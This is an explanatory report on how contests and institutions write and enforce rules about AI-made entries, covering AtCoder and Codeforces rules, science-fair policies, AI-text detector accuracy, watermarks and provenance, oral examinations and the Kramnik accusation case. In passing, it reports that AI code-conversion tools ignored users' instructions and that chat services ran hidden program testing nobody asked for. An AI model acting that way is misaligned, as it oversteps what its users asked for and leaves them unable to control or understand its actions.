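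The organiser of the Atari Homebrew Awards, known as James, faced a different difficulty because developers do not enter the awards. Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026) explains that James considers every game released for the old machines during the year. James wrote in the announcement, quoted in McFerran's *'I Saw No Path Forward'* (2026), that people could now create full games "without writing a single line of code". Some developers were releasing several games a week.

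According to GamesRadar+'s *"Flood of new AI games" kills retro homebrew competition*, James wanted to reward "only … humans who coded their own games" and considered three rules. Banning AI entirely would have excluded talented programmers who had used it only for a tedious task such as data entry. Allowing any use of AI would have pitted games that AI made in days against games that people had spent months coding by hand. Allowing limited use would have required James to know how much AI each developer had used, and some would not answer even when asked several times.

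"I saw no path forward", James wrote. Gach (2026) adds in *Atari Homebrew Awards Canceled Over Torrent Of AI Games* that relying on honest disclosure can lead to witch hunts and that detection software can flag innocent people.

James could instead have required developers to enter their games and sign a declaration. This would have excluded developers who would not answer, but not those who would lie. For someone who runs awards to celebrate a small community, a year of accusations may be worse than a year without a ceremony. James has only suspended the awards and hopes to resume them when things settle.

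Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, kept its puzzles and removed only the worldwide ranking of the fastest solvers. Its creator, Wastl, wrote that the ranking had become a major source of stress, that some people had even attacked the website, and that others wrongly concluded they were bad programmers because their times were slower. His explanation does not mention AI, though many people assume it was the reason. AI may have added to the strain. In 2023 Wastl had asked people not to let AI solve puzzles unattended until each day's ranking was full, according to the encyclopedia article *Advent of Code*.

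The worldwide ranking ended in 2025, after ten years, and Advent of Code (2026) does not have one either. People can still compete in private groups and set their own AI rules. Wastl discourages using AI to solve the puzzles, comparing it to sending a friend to the gym in your place. Fast solvers have lost the chance of worldwide recognition, but everyone else can still do nearly everything they did before. A school contest could similarly show pupils' games to an audience without choosing winners.

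### Evidence that a division works

AtCoder intends to adjust how often it holds short and long contests according to participation, but the numbers in each division will not be enough to judge the split. If 600 people choose With AI and 300 choose Human Only, both divisions may be healthy, or AtCoder may have divided a shrinking group. It should compare the total with earlier undivided contests and count how many former regulars return, especially those who left as AI use spread. It should also check whether people keep entering after the first few contests, when the novelty has worn off.

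Many entrants in a popular Human Only division could still be cheating. Both divisions will solve the same problem, so AtCoder can compare their scores. If Human Only scores rise quickly towards With AI scores, but supervised contestants working without AI don't improve similarly, some Human Only entrants are probably using AI in secret. AtCoder could also invite a random sample of Human Only entrants to an in-person contest and check whether they finish in roughly the same order as they did online.

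AtCoder could check how much spending affects results in the With AI division by asking entrants which AI plan they used and what rating they had before AI became common. If the price of the plan predicts their position better than their old rating does, the division is mostly ranking entrants by budget, and the case for an official AI with fixed credit becomes much stronger.

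## Where permitted help ends

AtCoder's planned Human Only division would still let entrants use some AI. According to AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), they could use it to translate the problem and complete their code, but not to debug the program or analyse its scores. They could also keep using AI for work or study during a contest. Any organiser who allows software has to decide where permitted help ends, and institutions disagree about whether anyone can state that limit clearly enough for honest people to follow it.

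Some organisers allow or ban particular products or features, whatever the entrant does with them. Others list the tasks that AI may do. Codeforces also forbids AI that replaces the contestant's own reasoning. A clear rule can still be widely broken, so whether organisers can catch offenders is a separate question.

### AtCoder's line from 2024 to 2026

AtCoder has changed its rule on AI help several times and usually explained why. The first version, in June 2024, covered only the beginner contest, where AI could by then solve about half of the problems. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024) gives two aims. People who worked as they had before AI should lose as little as possible, and contestants should easily be able to tell whether they were breaking the rule. AtCoder thought the second aim required it to either ban specific software outright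 or restrict what contestants fed into it, and it chose the latter.

Contestants could not paste the problem, or a screenshot of it, into any program, but the rule explicitly let them type in their own summary or even retype the whole text word for word (AtCoder, 2024). The ban on pasting included code editors, because an assistant such as Copilot might read the text there without the contestant intending it. The rule was easy to follow but rather odd, since a contestant who spent two minutes retyping a problem would get the same answer from a chatbot as one who pasted it. AtCoder conceded that this did not fit its first aim well, and that it often could not detect offenders.

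That version lasted five months. In November 2024 AtCoder banned AI from its beginner and intermediate contests, with a few exceptions. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC* (2024) explains that AI had not yet affected ratings much, but that many users were unhappy and enjoyed competing less. Contestants could still use AI to translate the problem or convert their program to another programming language, using prompts that AtCoder supplied. They could also use code completion, in which the editor suggests the next words or lines as someone types, but only to write faster, not to get ideas.

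Contestants could not control how much help AI completion gave them, as the completion rule required. A programmer who types the name of a function may want help with the spelling but receive the whole algorithm. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) banned AI completion in October 2025 because AtCoder found it difficult to separate permitted from prohibited completions clearly and to prevent sophisticated suggestions from appearing by accident. It also banned using AI to convert code between programming languages, after several reports that AI had ignored users' instructions.

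AtCoder kept an exception only for translation. The translation prompt tells the model not to summarise the problem or suggest a strategy, so this exception also depends on the model following instructions. AtCoder probably kept it because a ban would have hurt people who read the language of the problems poorly.

The October notice also extended the ban to AtCoder's hardest contest, which had been exempt because AtCoder planned to set only problems there that AI could not solve. When AtCoder split its intermediate contest into two divisions, it allowed AI again in the top one, but warned in its *Announcement Regarding ARC's Division System* that it might reverse this. It banned AI from that division in July 2025, once AI could solve many of the easier problems, according to its *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*. The ban on AI in the hardest contest came after a paid model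 solved one of its problems. The contest's problem-setter admitted having been overconfident about judging which problems AI could not solve.

AtCoder had a separate rule for optimisation contests, which allowed almost any use of AI except to mass-produce programs automatically. In August 2026 it banned AI in principle from the short optimisation contests, because AI could now do most of the contestant's work from the problem statement alone. It still allowed code completion by GitHub Copilot, Cursor and JetBrains AI Assistant, because these contests require much more code than algorithm contests and AtCoder thought a full ban would burden contestants too heavily. It added that completion tools respond immediately, without working through an approach to the problem, so they do not "at present" replace much of the contestant's thinking.

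AtCoder justifies its stricter rule for algorithm contests by noting that a contestant can prompt a completion tool by writing a comment that describes a function. Contestants can do the same in optimisation contests, so the two rules are consistent only because the contests test different things. One function may be the whole answer in an algorithm contest, but it is usually a small part of a long program in an optimisation contest. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) makes the same point about teaching, where technically similar uses of AI can be legitimate in one exercise and forbidden in another.

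### Help that nobody asked for

AI-written summaries in search results have made the limit on permitted help harder to follow. In July 2025 AtCoder (2025) expressly allowed contestants to read the summaries that Google puts above its results, but less than three months later it told them not to. A summary that merely appears on the screen is not automatically a violation, but deliberately using the feature can lead to suspension. AtCoder cannot see whether a contestant reads a summary that appears. It suggests switching to another search engine, installing a browser extension that hides the summaries or adding "-ai" to the query, and warns that the methods for hiding Google's summaries do not always work.

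Chat services caused similar trouble in the optimisation contests. AtCoder's June 2025 rule let contestants use AI agents, but not agents that internally tested several candidate programs and chose among them (AtCoder, 2025). Ordinary chat services then began to run such tests unasked. AtCoder briefly planned to allow these services in long contests, explaining that users could not accurately tell how the services behaved internally. The survey still did not settle whether the With AI division would permit this automatic testing and selection.

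### A line drawn by task: school science fairs

The Society for Science runs the Regeneron International Science and Engineering Fair (ISEF), where school pupils present projects sent by affiliated local fairs. A project may involve up to 12 months of research, so nobody could check which programs a pupil used. The Society instead permits or forbids AI help mostly according to the task.

Society for Science's *Use of generative AI to support a research project* (2025) lists fourteen uses of AI, adapted from guidance for history teachers, and permits seven. Pupils may ask AI for an article's key points before reading it, and need not cite this. They may have AI write the first version of a project's code if they identify the AI-written parts and keep a log of their prompts. If they keep a log, they may also ask which statistical test to use, but they must interpret the data themselves. AI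 may not write the first draft of an abstract, draw the conclusions or produce even a starter bibliography, but it may tidy the format of a bibliography the pupil has compiled.

The table restricts the use of AI for words and conclusions more tightly than for ideas. Pupils may develop ideas with a chatbot if they log the prompts, and may have to cite the chatbot "depending on circumstances". This leniency is surprising, since a good question may be the most original part of a project. But pupils have always got ideas from teachers and parents, and a ban on talking to a chatbot about a project would be almost impossible to enforce.

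The Society then put the main points into its rules. Under Society for Science's *International Rules for Pre-Collegiate Research* (2026), pupils may use AI as a resource from 2026-27 but must cite it. They may not have it write the research plan, abstract or poster, or create citations, because AI is known to invent references. Inappropriate use can disqualify a project, according to Society for Science's *International Rules for Pre-College Science Research* (2026).

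Every project also needs a new form on the support the pupil received. Society for Science's *Student Support Disclosure Form (2A)* (2026) requires pupils to state whether and where the project involved generative AI, and to provide a log of the prompts and responses. This is much better evidence than a yes or no, because a judge who reads the log can see whether the pupil or the AI proposed the experiment. But pupils who no longer have the log may write a summary instead, which lets them leave out parts that reflect badly on them.

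The wording still contains contradictions. The rule requires pupils to cite AI, while the table lets them ask for key points or grammar corrections without citing it. Society for Science's *AI Usage Chart* for its other big competition, the 2027 Regeneron Science Talent Search, describes grammar corrections as acceptable "without explicit citation" and, in the next sentence, requires pupils to credit them. Local fairs may set stricter rules, but Colorado's adopted the Society's approach in January 2026, according to CSEF's *Use of Generative AI in Research Projects Policy* (2026). Pupils can avoid the contradictions by declaring all AI use, and the Society could easily remove them.

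### The argument that no line can hold

Some critics think better-worded rules will not help. In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) argue that university schemes such as "traffic light" labels, which tell students how much AI they may use in an assignment, create an "enforcement illusion" because students can ignore the instructions. They say universities should change the assessment itself.

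The wider argument against drawing lines is that help comes in degrees, products change faster than rules, and entrants cannot see what their tools do. Critics conclude that however a rule is worded, some honest people will break it by accident and others will be able to hand over most of the work without breaking it. Defenders of clear lines can accept much of this, but they reply that a line can be arbitrary and still useful, like a speed limit.

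A completion tool may supply anything from a bracket to a whole program, and there is no obvious point where help with typing becomes writing the program for the user. People left to judge this for themselves reach different answers. Corbin, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the line?*, interviewed 19 students and 12 staff at an Australian university and found that students often worked out their own, sometimes complicated, rules about AI. Teachers were unsure what was appropriate and found it stressful to explain. Programming contestants also work out their own rules. A Codeforces member, bwadelyyyy (2026), in *A rough guide to usage of AI*, advises that contestants may have AI summarise a problem if they tell it not to give hints, although Codeforces forbids summaries.

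A rule does not have to follow a natural boundary, as long as people can tell which side of it they are on. Valve's rule about one key press triggering several actions mostly meets this standard. LakeCTF bans generative AI "of any form", including autocomplete. AtCoder also bans code completion in algorithm contests, but it lets contestants use code that AI wrote before the contest began (AtCoder, 2025). A contestant may therefore paste in a routine that a chatbot wrote the day before, but may not let an editor complete the same routine during the contest. This distinction isn't based on any theory of authorship, but it is easy to follow. Such a rule does forbid some harmless help.

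**Products change faster than rules.** GitHub (2026) reported that Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, moved to weekly releases in early 2026. If a contest's organizers reviewed its rules twice a year, about 26 new versions would come out between reviews. One of the spring releases built Copilot into the editor, so users no longer had to install it, according to Neowin's *Microsoft supercharges Visual Studio Code 1.116 with native AI*. In March, the Codeforces member Victor0902 (2026) had already written in *Autofill* that Copilot had appeared after an update and sometimes generated large chunks of well-known algorithms. The member asked whether this was allowed and, if not, how to remove it.

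How quickly a rule goes out of date depends on what it names. A ban on all generative AI needs no amendment when Copilot gains a feature. A short list of permitted resources also stays current. AMT's *2025 AIO Rules and Requirements* (2025), for an Australian programming olympiad, limited contestants to the competition site and a few reference sites for programming languages. Contestants could not use search engines, so the rules did not need to address AI summaries in search results.

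AtCoder's list of three approved completion products looks more fragile, because any of them could become much more capable under the same name. AtCoder's record so far does not show that strict rules last longer. The exception for completion that only saved typing lasted nearly eleven months, and the ban that replaced it had been in force for about as long when AtCoder confirmed it in August 2026.

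**Entrants cannot see what their tools do.** This premise is the hardest to answer. An entrant may sincerely believe that software only sharpened a picture. Nikon's disqualified winner, for example, believed that AI had only made features in the data visible. COMAP (2025), which runs mathematical modelling contests, allows AI but tells teams to declare it even when it is embedded in other programs, as with code completion. Teams cannot follow this rule if they haven't noticed that a program uses AI.

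Organisers can write rules about things entrants can observe, such as the programs they opened, the text they typed and the settings they chose. Visual Studio Code's *AI settings reference* lists a single setting that turns off all of the program's built-in AI features. That setting would have resolved Victor0902's second question, and an organiser could require contestants to use it. Organisers can also excuse accidental exposure, as AtCoder does with search summaries. Neither approach works for a chat service whose owner may change it suddenly. Organisers who allow such services have to either accept whatever the services do or supply one that they control.

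These premises therefore count most against rules that draw the line where a tool replaces the contestant's own work. Such a rule describes what organisers care about better than any list of products does, but contestants must judge how much the tool is doing for them, often with software they cannot inspect. It works better as a statement of purpose alongside a more clear-cut rule. Codeforces and AtCoder's algorithm contests both use it partly in this way, with examples of forbidden uses.

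Carrigan (2026) replies to Corbin, Dawson and Liu's objection about enforcement that stated expectations help norms develop and make more targeted misconduct procedures possible. That seems right, since an organiser can hardly punish someone fairly for breaking a rule that nobody could have understood. But the objection remains, because clear expectations do not guarantee compliance. Of the 55 policy documents in Ansari's sample, 31 define named categories of AI use, yet limited evidence suggests that many students do not complete the declarations their universities require.

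### One contestant under three rulebooks

Suppose a contestant in Brazil asks a chatbot to translate a problem into Portuguese. They then type the name of a function for testing whether a number is prime and accept Copilot's code for the rest. Finally, they search for how many divisors a number below a billion can have and read the AI summary above the results.

| Action | AtCoder algorithm contest | AtCoder short optimisation contest | Codeforces |
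|---|---|---|---|
| Translation by chatbot | Allowed with AtCoder's prompt | Allowed with AtCoder's prompt | Allowed if direct |
| Copilot's prime test | Forbidden | Allowed | Depends on the problem |
| AI search summary | Forbidden if used deliberately | Not among the listed exceptions | Depends on the search |

AtCoder and Codeforces have nearly the same rules on translation, but AtCoder requires contestants to use its prompt, so simply asking for a translation breaks AtCoder's rule and not Codeforces'. Their rules differ most on code completion. In AtCoder's optimisation contest, the same prime test would be a violation if it came from a product that is not on the list.

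On Codeforces, contestants may use AI code completion for syntax and minor suggestions but not for the core logic. Code that checks whether a number is prime is probably minor in a problem about delivery routes and central in one about prime numbers. Contestants may not know which it is until they have solved the problem. In the comments on Mirzayanov's announcement of the rule, one reader asked how getting a standard route-finding algorithm from AI differed from pasting it from a file prepared earlier. Another replied that the algorithm was "hardly any subproblem". Experienced contestants could easily disagree about other cases.

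The search is also easier to judge under AtCoder's rule. Codeforces' ban on giving AI part of the problem does not mention search engines. A general question about divisors seems acceptable, but if counting divisors is the main difficulty, the same question comes close to asking AI to solve a sub-problem.

### What would settle the matter

Organisers could test whether a rule on permitted help is clear without having to detect any cheating. They could write 30 short cases like these and ask a few hundred contestants, and the staff who judge complaints, whether each case is allowed. If nearly everyone agrees under a rule about tools but a third disagree under a rule about substitution, only the first rule is clear. Repeating the test six months later, with new versions of the same products, would show how quickly each rule goes out of date.

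A clear rule may still permit too much help or too little. AtCoder's permission for code completion is based on the claim that the approved tools save typing without replacing much thought. A supervised experiment could test this. Some contestants would solve optimisation problems with completion and others without it, then the groups would swap and solve comparable problems. If completion raised everyone's scores by a similar amount, AtCoder could keep it and spare people the typing. If it moved contestants with weak ideas ahead of those with better ones, AtCoder would have to ban it in optimisation contests too, however much code contestants then had to write by hand.

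## Whether finished work shows who made it

A clear rule about permitted help is of little use unless organisers can find out who broke it. The easiest evidence to collect is the entry itself, since everyone already submits one. Supporters of detection software argue that it requires no extra work from honest entrants and tests everyone the same way. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the best programs now recognise most prose written entirely by AI and very rarely flag human prose. The programs do much worse with edited writing and with code, and they cannot determine whose ideas the work contains.

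### What makes chess a special case

Chess officials can draw conclusions from moves alone because they have a record of each player's strength, many comparable decisions and a best move to compare them with. For screening, Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, is comfortable with a sample of 50 moves but prefers 100, which usually takes four games. The moves are nearly independent of each other, and Regan lowers the scores by 10 to 15 percent to allow for the remaining dependence.

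| Work | Record of the maker's level | Comparable decisions | Known best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess games | Rating | Dozens in each game | The engine's move |
| Essay or story | Seldom available to judges | Many words, all closely connected | None |
| Contest code | Rating on some sites | A few short programs | Correct output, but many ways to get it |
| Picture | Perhaps a portfolio | Often a single image | None |
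| Exam answers | Earlier marks | A handful of answers | A model answer |

Deciding to sound formal affects nearly every sentence a writer produces, so a 500-word essay contains far fewer than 500 independent choices. Exam answers are the most similar to chess, because a university can compare them with the student's earlier marks and a marking scheme. But matching the model answer is weaker evidence of outside help than matching a chess engine, because good students are supposed to give the model answer and no human can match an engine on every move.

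Detectors therefore compare a text with what AI models usually write, whereas Regan's test compares a player's moves with how well that player should be able to play. An honest person who happens to write in a style similar to an AI model's has no rating to cite as evidence.

### Prose written wholly by a person or by AI

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, reviews, résumés and extracts from novels, and on AI versions of them. Pangram, a commercial detector, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human. It was the only detector that could catch nearly all the AI text while wrongly flagging no more than 0.5 percent of human passages. The Becker Friedman Institute's 2025 brief on the study, which has the same title, reports that open-source detection misclassified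 up to 78 percent of human text.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a similar test with detector versions from June 2026 and 495 human passages by 99 authors. Pangram and its rival GPTZero flagged none of them. A third product, Originality.ai, flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages, which is a concern for short-story prizes. Each detector missed at most two of the 297 passages that AI models wrote from a simple request. Such passages are the easiest to detect, and some entrants will make detection harder.

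Zero errors in 495 attempts is a good result, but a detector that wrongly flags one human-written passage in 200 would also achieve it about one time in twelve. That detector would flag about 39 of the 7,806 stories entered for the 2026 Commonwealth prize if people had written all of them.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT. Even if it wrongly flagged 1 percent of essays, only about one applicant in 20 would have at least one flag. In 2025, 56 percent of applicants did, although they had all signed a statement that they had not used AI. Some of those flags may be wrong, but errors as rare as those before ChatGPT could explain hardly any of the increase.

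In 2023 Liang and colleagues found that the detectors available at the time were more likely to label English writing as AI-generated if it was by non-native speakers. Isley and colleagues later looked for this bias in GPTZero and found no evidence that it made more errors for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

Other detectors still do badly. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors, but not the leading commercial ones, on 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, each before and after a professional edited the English. On unedited documents from before ChatGPT, the share falsely flagged ranged from almost none to all, depending on the detector, so an organiser who uses a free detector without testing it could end up accusing everyone. Human editing raised one detector's false-flag rate from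 25 to 32 percent and lowered another's from 17 to 8 percent. The writers and their ideas had not changed, so these detectors were responding to style.

Autism, like language background, may put writers at risk of false accusations. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts the experience of autistic people who believe their way of writing led to such accusations.

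### Writing that AI has edited

Many entrants write something themselves and then ask AI to improve it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested AI detectors on 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After an AI model improved the prose, Pangram flagged 64 percent and GPTZero 38 percent. When the model instead wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram flagged 97 percent and GPTZero 84 percent.

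An organiser therefore cannot tell from a flag whether someone polished their own work with AI or had AI write it. The difference hardly matters under the Nebula rule, which forbids both, but matters a great deal under a rule like the Grammys', which requires only a meaningful human contribution. The researchers had asked the model for more than grammar corrections, so lighter editing might produce fewer flags.

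The two detectors also flagged 15 and 9 percent of 336 unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 27 percent of those in theology and 2 percent of those in chemistry, and Karr and colleagues conclude that detectors treat subjects unevenly. But if theologians' style explained this, Pangram should also have flagged about 20 of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period. It seems more likely that many of the recent authors had used AI.

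Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary, in about 45,000 human and AI texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. In most of their tests, these features separated AI writing from human writing with more than 90 percent accuracy. AI editing affected style differently, and the same features were much less effective at separating edited texts from purely human ones.

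A newer kind of detector estimates how much AI has changed each word. The overall estimate from *MixDetect* (2026) rises when AI edits a text further and hardly changes when one person edits another's work. This might help an organiser enforce a rule that allows light AI editing, if the organiser could define how much is too much, but it would not show who thought of the plot.

### Code

Human and AI programs are harder to tell apart, partly because a short problem leaves less room for personal style. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, set their detector to allow false flags on 1 percent of human files. The rate also stayed below 1 percent on ordinary code, where the detector flagged between 0.55 and 0.81 percent of 19,445 files from projects started before 2022. But at that setting it caught only about half of the files in which AI had written some or all of the code.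 It did well when AI had written the whole file from a description, but much worse when AI had filled gaps in a person's program, which is close to what code completion does.

Detectors misjudge honest programmers more often on unfamiliar code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million samples in nine programming languages. The paper's best model for sorting code into human, AI, mixed and disguised AI misclassified 23 percent of the human samples and labelled 58 percent of the mixed samples as wholly AI-written.

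*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a human-written function that a detector misclassified as AI code because its one-line body was so concise and had no comments. Contestants with two hours to solve five problems often write code like that. Codeforces would be unwise to remove anyone based on a detector's score alone.

### Human judges

People are usually worse than the best software at recognising AI text. The University of Reading's *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers to real psychology exams. The AI answers went undetected 94 percent of the time and, on average, got higher marks than students' answers.

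Newer studies have mostly had similar results. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and collected 34 estimates of accuracy in telling AI work from human work. Only eight were clearly better than chance, and only two of those were among the 24 estimates for text. In one study, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones, so they wrongly suspected about a third of the human texts.

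The review is a little too pessimistic because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. The results from two admissions raters who identified 97 and 99 percent of AI-written statements therefore count as inconclusive. Practice seems to help. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), five people who knew AI writing well judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was almost always right. But having five people read every story entered for the Commonwealth prize would require about 39,000 readings.

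Given one human and one AI essay, the admissions officers in the study by Isley and colleagues would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 percent of the time. But the researchers relied on GPTZero, an AI detector, to determine which essays were AI-written, so any mistakes it made would distort that figure.

How well people distinguish AI images from real ones depends heavily on which pictures they see. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, showed 165 people photographs and AI images chosen to be difficult, and they were right 54 percent of the time. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), people recognised about 80 percent of real images, but only 58 percent of AI images of everyday life and 40 percent of those showing more sensitive scenes. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting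 AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that young adults correctly identified about 85 percent of both real and AI-generated portraits. The best AI models now do better, although the young adults are still better at knowing how sure to be.

Even at 85 percent accuracy, judges would wrongly suspect about one honest photographer in seven. A little training might reduce that. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute session with 57 example images helped American government analysts tell real images from AI-generated ones.

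### Camera files, signatures and watermarks

Evidence from the process is most useful when it is independent of the finished work. In Regan's example from online chess, a player's moves give a z-score of 3.5, and so does the way the player clicks and switches windows. If the two are independent, the combined z-score is nearly 5. Combining a detector's score with a judge's feeling that a story sounds like ChatGPT adds much less, because both depend on the same words.

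For a photograph, the simplest evidence is the raw file, which stores the readings from the camera's sensor before software turns them into a finished picture. A judge can compare it with the entry to see what the entrant added or removed. The file is strong evidence that a camera recorded the scene, but it does not show who pressed the shutter or whether the photographer staged the scene. The check takes the judge a few minutes and requires no extra work from an entrant who saved the file. Many phones and simple cameras do not save one by default.

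Content Credentials, an open standard backed by camera and software companies, attach a signed history to a file. When someone takes a picture, a compatible camera calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. An editing program can then add a record of the changes and sign the new version. Anyone can check whether the signatures are valid and whether the file has changed since it was last signed.

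A valid Content Credentials signature shows that a particular device or program signed that version of the file, but not that the scene was genuine, since a camera will also sign a photograph of a printed picture. A missing record shows very little, because many cameras do not create one and some websites remove it. Checking is free and takes seconds, but requiring Content Credentials in a contest would force some entrants to buy a new camera.

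Watermarks give evidence of AI use. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to the pixels of an image as the company's AI generates it, and software can detect the pattern. In text, it slightly alters how often the model picks one suitable word over another, which becomes detectable over a long enough passage. The watermark is good evidence that a program using SynthID produced or altered at least part of the file, but it does not show how much the entrant did. Its absence does not rule out other generators. The check costs almost nothing per entry, so organisers have little reason not to run it, as long as they let the entrant explain a positive result.

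### Drafts and notebooks

Many word processors save earlier versions of a document, and some tools record every keystroke. A judge can use these records to see whether a story grew over several weeks, with false starts and rewritten scenes, or appeared in a few large blocks. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation before acting on a detector's flag.

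A long version history is good evidence that someone worked on the text, but it does not show whether the ideas came from a chatbot in another window. A large block of pasted text may be a chapter that the writer drafted elsewhere. If reading a history takes 15 minutes, checking the 25 stories on the Commonwealth prize's last shortlist would take about six hours. Entrants pay nothing if their software already keeps versions, but they give up some privacy.

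A research notebook helps show who did the work in a science project. Dated entries, raw measurements and failed experiments let a judge check that the results on the poster follow from work the pupil did. They are weaker evidence of who proposed the experiment or interpreted it, so the log of AI prompts that ISEF requires is a useful addition. Someone can also write up a notebook afterwards, although months of consistent measurements are difficult to invent. Keeping a notebook takes a serious pupil little extra effort, and judges can ask about a few entries during an interview.

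Organisers have much less evidence for choosing among these records than for choosing a detector. Outsiders have measured the error rates of Pangram and GPTZero, but there seem to be no comparable figures for judges who read edit histories or notebooks.

### Questioning the maker

An organiser can also question the maker, as RITSEC did in writing. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) notes that an oral exam helps show whether the work is original and the student understands it, but takes a lot of time and is hard to check afterwards without a full transcript.

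Conversational exams take about half an hour of an examiner's time per person. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite a course whose staff spent 20 hours examining 40 students. They also describe courses with hundreds of students, where trained teaching assistants conducted the exams and marked them pass or fail. Human examiners also differ in strictness, which changed about one in 25 pass or fail decisions in one British clinical exam for doctors.

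AI examiners are much cheaper than human ones. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes one used at New York University after many students could not explain their own polished reports in class. An AI voice questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026 about their projects and a case from the course, for an average of 22 and 30 minutes respectively. Three AI models then graded the transcripts. Grading cost less than a dollar a student, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the speaking. Without the subscription, a half-hour exam would cost about $3.40, compared with about $25 for two human graders.

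Before reading each other's reasons, the three graders gave identical marks only 29 percent of the time in autumn and 49 percent in spring. Afterward, those figures rose to 74 and 86 percent. The graders became more consistent, but they could have adopted each other's mistakes. The instructor graded the autumn exams separately and gave higher marks, but accepted most of the graders' lower marks after reading the evidence. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that this comparison was informal.

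In autumn, the examiner often asked several questions at once. When told to choose a case at random, it picked the same one in six of the first seven exams, so later students could have prepared for it. The researchers moved the random choice into ordinary code and reduced the share of turns in which the examiner asked several questions from 31 to 11 percent.

About two-thirds of the students who answered a survey thought the spoken exam tested their real understanding. In autumn, 83 percent found it more stressful than a written exam, compared with 63 percent in spring. One student knew the material but struggled to explain it in English under pressure. A spoken check may therefore bring back some of the disadvantage for non-native speakers that better text detectors seem to have reduced.

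Challen and Zilles tested a typed version of the exam, run by an AI interviewer, with 11 students. It covered three topics in 20 minutes and cost about 25 cents per student. Their testing ended with a pilot in a supervised room, because a chatbot could otherwise supply the answers to a typed exam. The New York students had to record themselves on a webcam for a similar reason. When Challen and Zilles reviewed the transcripts, they found that the grading needed to credit only ideas that came from the student, not from the AI interviewer.

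Both trials tested understanding, and neither included a group of students who had knowingly let AI do their project, so they cannot show how often questioning would expose such students or how often nervous but honest students would fail. A student who had studied the AI's work carefully might do well. A university certifying understanding could reasonably accept that result, but a novel-writing prize could not.

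### A trial with the truth on record

An experiment could compare all these kinds of evidence if the researchers knew how each entry was made. They could recruit 900 people to write a story, solve programming problems or complete a small research project. A third would work without AI, a third would use it only for polishing, and a third would let it do most of the work. Each group would need enough non-native speakers to show whether error rates differ for them. The researchers would record every participant's screen but not show the judges the recordings.

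One panel of judges would see only the finished work, and another would also see a detector's score. A third would get the drafts, files or notebooks as well, and a fourth could also question each entrant for ten minutes. No panel would know how many people had used AI. If a panel accused none of the 300 people who worked without AI, its true rate of false accusations would probably be below 1 percent. To show that the rate was below one in 1,000, the researchers would need about 3,000 such people.

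Organisers could then choose the evidence that took the least effort to collect, provided it kept false accusations below their limit and still identified most of the people who had let AI do the work. If ten minutes of questioning worked as well without drafts as with them, a writing prize could stop requiring drafts.

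## Who bears the risk of a false accusation

Such a trial would show how often each kind of evidence misleads judges, but organisers would still have to decide how many wrongful punishments to accept in order to catch more cheats.

Accusations can also do harm before any official body has reached a finding. A recent chess ruling in the case of former world champion Vladimir Kramnik covers this in detail.

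### The Kramnik decision

*Case no. 12/2025* (FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission, 2026) sets out the complaints against Kramnik, who from September 2023 posted statistics on the social network X about online players, especially those in Titled Tuesday. In May 2024 he listed twelve leading players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays". He repeatedly asked whether the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky had used an engine, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions. The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had caused him severe distress, including panic attacks. In 2025 Kramnik published a letter threatening Navara with legal action. Naroditsky died in October 2025, and the commission made no finding about the cause of his death.

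Kramnik denied accusing anyone. He said he had published accurate figures and asked for an investigation, that Navara had misunderstood one of his posts, and that he was not responsible for what other people read into his posts. According to World Chess, he said after the ruling that FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns".

FIDE's Fair Play Commission had asked Regan and other experts to examine the claims. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. The experts also warned against reading much into long winning streaks. Someone who wins 90 percent of their games, each independent of the last, should have about 15 streaks of 40 or more wins in 10,000 games.

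Kramnik replied that he studied "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks. He had not fully disclosed his method, and he refused to answer the investigators' questions because he disputed their authority. The three-member panel hearing the case therefore gave him the benefit of the doubt and declined to rule on whether the method worked. It added that even a reliable method would not excuse disciplinary offences.

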